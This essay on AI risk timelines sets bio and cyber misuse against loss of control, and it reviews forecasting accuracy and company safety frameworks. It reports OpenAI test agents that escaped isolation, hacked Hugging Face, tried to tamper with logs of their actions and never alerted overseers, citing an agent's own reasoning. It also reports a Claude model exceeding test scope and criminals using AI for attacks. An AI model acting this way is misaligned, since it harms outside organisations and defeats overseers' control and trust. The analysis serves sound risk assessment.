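Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with known kinds of weapons, and the higher one covers help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

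The lower threshold is the closer match to disruptive misuse, for which a known pathogen would be enough. But Anthropic first introduced its biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help. Opus 4 was also one of the models in Hong's trial, where the average benefit was modest at most. Treating a model as over the threshold is therefore a precaution, and it is weak evidence that an ordinary attacker could succeed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version of the higher threshold, so judgements from early and late 2026 may not be strictly comparable.

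Safeguards can also be missing without the public knowing, and a model above the misuse threshold is only as safe as the least protected route to it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that should stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

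### More software flaws, and more attacks

There is far more data on cyberattacks. When researchers find a flaw in software, they usually record it in a public catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher credits AI with most of the flaws now being reported. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) says changes in how people report flaws also contributed. In July it relayed a forecast of about 66,000 entries for the year, which VulnCheck's count had far exceeded by mid-November.

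Most of these flaws never lead to an attack. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) found 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published. The share was 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could trace to AI-assisted discovery, so these were no more likely to lead to attacks than other flaws. He concludes that AI's impact so far has been "real but modest".

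Even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, attacks increase as the total number of flaws grows. Cornelißen reports that the share was still about 1.4% in November. If that applies to the year's total, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws by then, and the rate had risen from about 80 new ones a month in the first half of the year to about 200 a month afterwards. These figures are rough, because the November percentage may just repeat the earlier one.

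Google uses a narrower definition and also found an increase. Its Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*), or about two-thirds more per month. The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. Google's analysts suggest that attackers may find it easier to use AI to turn published fixes into attacks than to discover unknown flaws. This fits the experiment in which an open-weight model turned Firefox fixes into attacks.

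Attackers are also getting faster by one measure. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication was about 200, much as in the two previous years.

These counts don't measure how much damage attackers did. A third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons. One flaw in hospital software could matter more than all of those combined. VulnCheck and Google also both sell security products, though they reached different conclusions.

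### Attacks in which people used AI

In the best-documented individual attacks, AI did more of the work than these totals suggest. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

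That November, Anthropic described a more autonomous operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code to target about 30 companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. It also reported that Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as secret.

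Several outside security researchers doubted the 80–90% figure. Anthropic had published no technical traces of the attack for others to check, and the hackers had relied mostly on widely available tools. The criticism is fair, but the low success rate matters more, because an operation can be highly automated without being very effective.

Amazon's security team investigated a third case in early 2026. A person or small group with limited hacking skills used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. They exploited weak passwords and exposed login pages, and usually moved on when a target was better protected. AI let them attack on a scale that would previously have required a larger and more skilled team.

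Scale matters for disruptive misuse because hospitals and local governments often have poor security too. None of these three operations came close to disabling a whole country's hospitals, but they show that AI had become useful to attackers by early 2026. The claim that a disruptive attack is now practical is an inference from what newer models can do, and the strongest evidence for it comes from an incident with no human attacker.

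### The Hugging Face incident

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes an internal test that OpenAI was running in July 2026 to measure its models' cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 agents to the test and intended each to work in isolation. Instead, the agents exchanged messages, gained access to the internet without permission, and hacked into Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

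The agents were apparently trying to complete their tests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents reasoned that the information they lacked might be on an outside website. They first broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, apparently did not find what they needed, and turned to Hugging Face on 9 July.

Many of the agents recognised that this was out of bounds. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided against deleting or restarting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had gained. Investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that alerted it.

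OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It then connected the attack with the break-in on its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already missed, or failed to act on, several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. It also reports that the agents got into other outside organisations' systems.

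The known harm was limited. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached five customer datasets, which seemed to relate to test material, as well as internal login credentials, a database and some source code repositories. Hugging Face found no altered software among what it had released to users, but Dubach warns that this does not prove the agents could not have altered it. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, the incident would count as a deviation, the mildest degree of loss of control.

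OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company is tightening network access and confinement in its research systems, testing their security automatically and regularly, and monitoring agents' written reasoning more widely. The company is also changing how it trains models and checks their alignment, and handling incidents through one central process.

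OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Its researchers had evidently been running capable agents with less protection than its customers' agents had. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that the real lesson is this kind of failure, not a new AI capability. Better management could probably have prevented the break-in, but the models of 2023 could not have broken into another company however badly they were managed.

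### Other test agents that reached real systems

Anthropic's models have also reached real targets during tests. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, but has since stopped doing so.

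Four earlier incidents involved a different mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an outside partner had built the tests and accidentally connected them to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so these cases are much better evidence that the model could get into a real company's systems than that it would knowingly attack one.

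Anthropic found three of the four incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August while preparing records to share with METR. It then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The wider search suggests that such incidents are rare. But nobody noticed for seven months that a model had broken into somebody's computers, and the warning interval in some of the faster scenarios is shorter than that.

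In each of these cases, the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards because testers wanted to measure its full ability. A company needs such tests to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. But these tests can also make the testers and anyone connected to their network the first people exposed to a dangerous capability.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

In its August risk report, which covers its models up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also thinks they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect. If they do have such misalignment, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

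In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

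Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and more access could have changed their view in either direction. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement, because a safety case that depends on limited capability fails when capability jumps. Suppose a catastrophe requires a misaligned model, enough capability to carry it out, and safeguards that fail to stop it. With invented chances of 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If a breakthrough raises the chance that the model is capable enough from 1% to 60%, and the company's training and monitoring stay exactly as good as before, the risk rises to 3%, or about one in 33.

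A new paradigm could also weaken the other parts of the argument. Anthropic thinks hidden misalignment is unlikely partly because of its experience with earlier models, which would count for less if the next model learned in a different way. Monitoring that relies on readable reasoning could fail at the same time. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which could happen even without a new method.

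METR was also less sure than Anthropic about whether models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much greater access, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the date it concerned. If progress had jumped in the meantime, the warning would have come too late to be of much use.

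Outside reviewers can also foresee a danger without being able to say when it will arrive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without their developer's permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR expected rogue deployments that are harder to shut down to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". The Hugging Face break-in followed in July. It was the kind of problem METR had anticipated, but it was not as hard to shut down as the deployments METR was worried about.

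### Which danger is closer?

AI agents hacked a company on their own before anyone is publicly known to have used AI to knock out a country's hospitals, but that does not mean catastrophic loss of control became possible before disruptive misuse. An agent that breaks into a website to get better test results is far from being able to keep itself running against people determined to stop it, while a criminal with the same agent might already have most of what a disruptive cyberattack requires.

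On that reasoning, the leading companies' best models had probably crossed the misuse threshold for some cyberattacks by July 2026. Attackers may have had to wait longer, because the companies' public models carry safeguards. If the lag Epoch AI found for cyber capabilities holds, anyone may be able to download models as skilled as those that broke into Hugging Face around the start of 2027. Defenders have until then to find and fix flaws. Early exploitation has grown modestly so far, which suggests they are doing a reasonable job.

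It is not yet clear where biological misuse belongs in the order. The only large laboratory trial found little benefit for novices, but it tested models that are now old. Anthropic's later judgement is precautionary and concerns known weapons. Biological misuse could have become practical during 2026 without public evidence, or it could still require laboratory skills that no model can teach in writing.

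The argument that the two dangers are not equally close rests on the limits of what the Hugging Face agents managed to do. They pursued a narrow aim, left thousands of recoverable records, and showed no sign that they could keep running once OpenAI tried to stop them. A catastrophe would take far better concealment, planning and persistence. No one has directly measured how far the best models are from having those skills, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods apply to this question.

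The record therefore suggests that, for cyberattacks, disruptive misuse becomes possible before catastrophic loss of control, though nobody can measure by how much. Minor harms from both have already appeared together. The agents at OpenAI had the hacking skills and were willing to ignore their instructions. They mostly lacked the ability to stay hidden and carry out long plans, which a breakthrough in continual learning or reliability could supply.

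## What forecasters expect and how often they have been surprised

Nobody has measured how soon an AI might gain the skills in concealment and long-range planning that the Hugging Face agents lacked, but many people have published forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters have often been close on the next year's test scores but have missed some jumps in dangerous abilities, including one in virology that most of them expected about five years later than it came. Most published dates are extrapolated from current methods, although three-quarters of the researchers who answered a 2025 survey doubted that those methods would be enough.

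### Do researchers expect a new paradigm?

AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. About two-thirds worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and more than half were in North America. Of those who answered a question about "scaling up current AI approaches", 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that this would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

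Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the AGI figure probably represents fewer than 475 people. The figure also has no date attached, so a respondent could have believed that AGI needs a new paradigm and expected one the following year. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing, because AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models came out. Some respondents may have counted those models as more scaling and others as something new.

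Many respondents envisioned a big change. Among those who answered about reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Language models produced the mathematics results of 2026, which counts against this view, although symbolic proof checkers verified some of the work.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thought AI still needed to learn from few examples, learn continuously, and have better long-term memory, reasoning and planning (Fortune, 2026). An AI acting alone needs most of these abilities much more than an AI assisting a human attacker does, so progress on them would probably bring forward the control threshold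 more than the misuse threshold.

The other camp expects current methods to reach AGI with more computation and gradual improvements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in this camp's favour that the relation between scale and performance has been remarkably consistent. It also describes a stronger version of the sceptical view, in which current systems could neither become AGI nor invent the design that would. In that case, AGI would have to wait until people, rather than automated research, found the new paradigm.

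No later survey seems to have put AAAI's question to AI researchers again, so it is hard to say how their views have changed. The closest is a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts, who are not specialists in how AI works. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. They interpret this to mean that the first group expects scaling to keep working and the second expects breakthroughs that make frontier AI cheap.

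### How soon might a replacement come?

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) uses Lindy's law to dispute a conclusion often drawn by people who believe AGI needs a new paradigm, that it must be far off. The law follows from the assumption that we are looking at an era from a random point in its life. If the era has lasted *a* years so far, the chance that it will last at least *t* more is *a* / (*a* + *t*), because it will last that long only if we are now within that first fraction of its total length. The chance is three-quarters when *t* is a third of *a*, and one half when *t* equals *a*.

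The rule's answer depends on which era one thinks is ending. Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to today's models, and the answers for them differ widely.

| Era to be replaced | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
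| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

Alexander picks the middle rows because leading critics think the field went wrong there. LeCun accepts deep learning but not language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else.

The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. The rule uses only the age of an era, not how many people are trying to end it. Alexander argues that the time between advances stays about constant because growth in the number of researchers roughly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He thinks the field is now growing unusually fast, so the wait should be shorter than the rule implies. For example, if research effort had doubled every two years since 2017 and kept doing so, and the rule applied to total effort instead of years, the 25% point would come in about ten months and the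 median in just under two years. If ideas also became harder to find at the same rate, the rule's original estimates would not change.

The estimate is best treated as a reason not to be confident that the wait will be long. A replacement for the transformer might also be a step towards AGI but not the last one needed, in which case AGI would arrive after the replacement.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, which from mid-2025 means between 2030 and 2050, and adds that nobody really knows. His range is compatible with the estimate from Lindy's law, a different method, which gives a 31% chance that something replaces the transformer before 2030, 42% between 2030 and 2050, and 27% later. Both estimates are so wide that their agreement is only weak support for either. Byrnes's example shows that a forecaster can expect AGI to arrive very abruptly without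 expecting it soon.

### Would a new method continue the old trend?

Alexander's second claim, that a new paradigm would keep progress going at about the same rate, matters more for the warning interval. He thinks AI companies will not risk switching to a new paradigm while language models keep improving. If that improvement stops, he expects only a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already know about.

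Recent history partly supports his view. Reasoning methods probably kept OpenAI's models improving while their log-perplexity hardly changed. But with reasoning models, progress on most of Epoch AI's measures became faster than before, as it had in image recognition after AlexNet.

Byrnes adds a theoretical objection, which is that performance improves with computation at different rates under different learning methods. A well-known 2020 study of language models found different curves for this relationship in transformers and in an older kind of network. He therefore regards today's curves as irrelevant to the next paradigm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly calls forecasts beyond a shift away from today's methods "quite vacuous" because nobody knows how much computation, data or energy the new methods would need.

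Alexander's argument is better at explaining where a new trend would start than how steep it would be. A company would adopt a new method only if it worked at least as well as the old one, so the argument sets a minimum for the starting point but no maximum. His reason for expecting companies to wait also does not apply to a small group with no language-model business to protect.

### How good have short-term forecasts been?

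In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, but Google's Minerva model reached 50% at the end of June 2022, three years early. Minerva was a language model with extra training on mathematical text, so this faster-than-expected progress did not require a new paradigm. Leading models have since solved nearly all of the problems.

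A second jump followed a change of method. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, from 2% to about 25%. A year later the best score was 40.7%, and by late 2026 models were solving problems that no one had solved before.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares that year's results with predictions from 421 people. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. They also expected unusually fast progress, with half predicting that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

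| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but more than half of the rise from 2% to 40.7% came with the announcement of o3, and the survey's organisers added the new score to the questions. A forecast can be right about the score at the end of a year without showing that most of the change will come in one step. The timing of that step matters most to anyone relying on a warning interval.

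The largest miss in the table was on the hacking test, where scores rose 47 points and forecasters had expected 27. Forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological and similar weapons from medium to high during the year, and a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for autonomy from low to medium. OpenAI did both, so the surprises were larger on the misuse side. If that is typical, the misuse threshold may arrive earlier than people expect, which would lengthen the interval between the two thresholds. But one year and a handful of questions cannot establish a pattern, and companies set their own ratings.

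Public concern grew more slowly than forecasters had predicted. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. AI also advanced faster than expected in some dangerous fields, and together these results weaken the hope that early signs will prompt preparation.

A larger surprise came in 2026, when AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. About a year earlier, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had reported on a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists and others. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. Panelists with low forecasts had often argued that such problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" beyond the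 current paradigm. It seems more likely that they underestimated the current paradigm than that it had changed without their knowing.

Grey and Segerie write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Most of these tests fit that pattern, but forecasters have expected too much when researchers measured what people could do with AI's help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the novice laboratory trial in Massachusetts. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, predicted 16%.

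### What a surprise did to estimates of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* records in advance how forecasters thought a particular surprise in AI capabilities should change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. According to an article republished by Wish Pittsburgh, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first with no conditions and then under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

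The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended.

The experts' numbers are consistent only if they thought the ability was unlikely to arrive by early 2026. Anyone who put the risk at 1.5% if the ability arrived, and thought there was more than a 20% chance of it arriving by then, should have put the overall risk above 0.3% (20% of 1.5%). This check is approximate because the medians come from different people, but it shows how a low estimate of risk can depend on an unstated belief about timing.

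On these figures, the arrival of o3 should have made the risk five times as high, but later estimates do not show such a rise. When Parry's team surveyed its forecasters, in August 2025 or later, their median estimate of the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also covered outbreaks that killed fewer people but did a trillion dollars of damage. After the forecasters learned the trial's disappointing result, the median fell to 0.2%.

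Differences between the two groups may explain some of this. Companies had also begun to add safeguards, which the first group thought would help a great deal. That group put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if companies also made their models harder to trick and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. People may also take an ability seriously while it is hypothetical, then find reasons to discount the test once a model passes it.

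The laboratory trial suggests that some discounting was justified, because good answers about experiments did not make novices good at doing them. But continuing to discount would be dangerous if a later breakthrough let novices turn such answers into successful experiments. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected novices with AI to succeed 7% of the time in a repeat trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They said their estimate of the annual risk would rise to 1.3% if half succeeded.

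### How forecasters have revised their dates

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both later and earlier. The *AI 2027* scenario used dates close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, co-author Eli Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, subsequently moved its dates later, then earlier again in 2026.

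The AI Futures Project's main early milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Their reasons included METR's revised time-horizon tests, results from newer models, and their judgement that time horizons were doubling in less than the 5.5 months they had assumed. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and reported somewhat more confidence in them.

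The original version of this model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computation (chips multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) the milestone would require. Such a model can represent a new paradigm only as a change in the growth rate or in the amount required, not as an event after which the old relation between computation and ability no longer holds. This approach is reasonable for a milestone two years away, but much less reasonable for the control threshold if Byrnes or LeCun is right.

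The panel that underestimated AI in mathematics expects AGI much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The forecast uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform nine in ten professionals at most of the non-physical tasks in every professional occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

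That survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, close to the experts' year-end forecast. The same panelists had already raised their expectations of AI's effect on society since summer 2025, superforecasters about twice as much as experts.

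None of these forecasts gives the warning interval, which depends on the gap between two dates. Moving both dates a year earlier leaves the interval unchanged. One commenter on the project's first 2026 update expected automated programming slightly sooner than Lifland did but AI that surpasses top experts slightly later, and so a longer gap between them. The commenter admitted that these views were "not that stable" (AI Futures Project).

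### Why wider uncertainty can call for an earlier start

Suppose a defence, such as factories that can produce vaccines quickly, takes three years to build, and two people both have a median of nine years for a dangerous breakthrough. One is sure it will come between seven and eleven years from now, with every date in that range equally likely. The other uses Lindy's law. The chance that the defence comes too late is the chance that the breakthrough happens before the defence is finished, three years after work on it begins.

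| Work begins | Too late, if the date is 7 to 11 years away | Too late, under Lindy's law |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0% | 25% |
| In 3 years | 0% | 40% |
| In 5 years | 25% | 47% |

Suppose two people give the same median date, but the second thinks a much earlier date is more likely than the first does. The first can wait five years to start preparing and run the same risk that the second runs by starting today. A debate about median dates would miss this disagreement. Doubt about whether AI needs a new paradigm tends to widen the range of possible dates in both directions, and the early dates matter most for work that takes years.

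Lindy's law also gives a 25% chance that the breakthrough is more than 27 years away, and a specialised factory might be obsolete by then. Wide uncertainty therefore supports starting early on measures that are cheap to maintain or useful for other reasons more than it supports expensive measures aimed at a single kind of AI.

Waiting for more evidence may not be sensible, because a clear signal might not come at least three years before the danger. In a comment exchange, the AI Futures Project said another year of data should usually narrow its forecasts but could easily widen them, especially if progress looked slower and the possible dates spread over more years. Byrnes expects at most two years between a new paradigm seeming irrelevant and superintelligence, so a three-year project that starts at the first impressive result would finish too late. He therefore wants researchers to work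 out alignment methods and safe testing procedures while the next paradigm still seems irrelevant. If it resembles the brain, he adds, they can begin by studying brains.

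## Safety plans that assume gradual progress

Unlike Byrnes, the leading AI companies mostly plan to react to dangers as they appear. They test each new model, watch for dangerous abilities and intend to add safeguards before those abilities arrive. This can still work if progress speeds up somewhat. Most of the existing plans would fail if progress came in a single large jump, and a cheap new method could fall outside nearly all of them.

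### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind has stated the assumption of gradual progress more openly than most. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from AI and lists the beliefs on which its plan depends. One is "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computation and research effort grow fairly gradually. Shah and colleagues set no limit on how fast capabilities could improve in calendar time, because they think automated research might accelerate progress dramatically.

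Suppose that each doubling of the inputs adds one point of capability, and that the misuse and control thresholds are six points apart. AI then takes six years to get from one threshold to the other if inputs double every year, and six months if they double every month. Progress is continuous in both cases, because developers can train and test a model after every doubling. It would not be continuous if one doubling added eight points. Approximate continuity therefore gives developers a series of weaker models to learn from, but it doesn't guarantee how much time they will have to learn from them.

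Shah and colleagues conclude from this assumption that developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models and find mistaken beliefs as they go. They also conclude that developers need only plan for the capabilities that could arise over the next several increases in scale. Their plan covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks that superintelligence would bring to later work.

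A sudden jump in capability would also make AI harder to supervise. Shah and colleagues expect people to need AI's help in overseeing AI more capable than they are, and note that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability widens. With gradual progress, a company could use a model it already trusts to check a slightly better one, but after a large jump, its best trusted model might understand little of what the new one was doing. Restricting what a model can access depends less on the size of the gap, though a far more capable model would also be better at getting around the restrictions.

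The plan also assumes that AI training methods will stay somewhat similar. It deals with models that learn by gradient descent, the error-correcting procedure used to train today's neural networks, and favours safeguards that developers can easily add to their existing training process. Shah and colleagues give priority to risks where they can foresee how the necessary abilities might arise, which is almost by definition difficult for an unknown paradigm.

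Shah and colleagues' main evidence is that AI progress "does not appear to be this discontinuous", where "this" means a single step from the chatbots of early 2025 to AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete. No past shift in machine learning has come close to that. But a much smaller jump could skip the warning interval, and the record of jumps in single abilities, such as Go and mathematics, is less reassuring. Approximate continuity is a reasonable forecast for general capability, but a safety plan that relies on it alone has little protection if the forecast is wrong. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that after a single-step leap there would very likely be "some major problem that we failed to foresee".

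### Thresholds, tests and safety margins

Company safety frameworks base their rules on the assumption that progress will be gradual. A company names a dangerous ability, decides which test score would indicate it, and prepares safeguards based on a forecast of when a model will reach that score. Until then, the company can argue that the model is safe because it is unable to cause the harm, which Shah and colleagues call an inability argument. METR relied mainly on this kind of argument when it agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk. Once a model reaches the score, the company has to show instead that its safeguards hold up when skilled people try to defeat them.

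AI companies' early safety frameworks scheduled tests according to growth in effective computation (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch other improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests after a twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Companies have since revised these rules, but they still help show how a sudden jump in progress would affect testing.

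Because a model can improve between tests, companies also want an alarm to go off before a model reaches the threshold itself. Suppose the alarm is *m* points below the threshold, capability rises by *r* points a year, and tests are *d* years apart. In the worst case a model falls just short of the alarm at one test, and the company learns nothing until the next. The notice it then has is

*m* / *r* − *d*

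If the margin is one point, progress is two points a year and the company tests every three months, it gets at least three months' notice. If progress doubles to four points a year, the guaranteed notice falls to zero. Testing continuously would restore the three months, but getting more notice than that would require a wider margin, which means accepting costly safeguards earlier.

Now suppose the misuse threshold is at 10 and the control threshold at 16, with alarms at 9 and 15. In January the company's best model scores 8.8, and no alarm goes off. By April the company has trained a model with a new method, and it scores 16.8 on the next test. The company has passed both thresholds between tests, even though the January test was perfectly accurate. It might have planned to spend the spring on filters against misuse and the following three years on ways of containing an AI that resisted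 control, but it now needs both at once.

The late test would still help against misuse, because the company could keep the model away from the public. It would help less against loss of control, which could begin during the test, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

Testing during a training run is a partial remedy. If a new method made training 100 times as efficient, a company that tested after every fourfold increase would have to stop three times during a run of the usual size. But it would have to know beforehand how much the method improved efficiency, which small experiments may not show if the advantage grows with scale.

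### Tests that do not depend on the trend

Karnofsky proposed a form of testing that relies less on forecasts. The six abilities on his list are "tripwires" for if-then commitments. If a model has one of these abilities, the company must have specified safeguards in place or delay release or development. He reserves tripwires for threats that could cause at least $10 billion in damage and that need difficult safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from determined thieves. He reasons that simple precautions don't need a tripwire because companies can take them as soon as a risk seems at all plausible.

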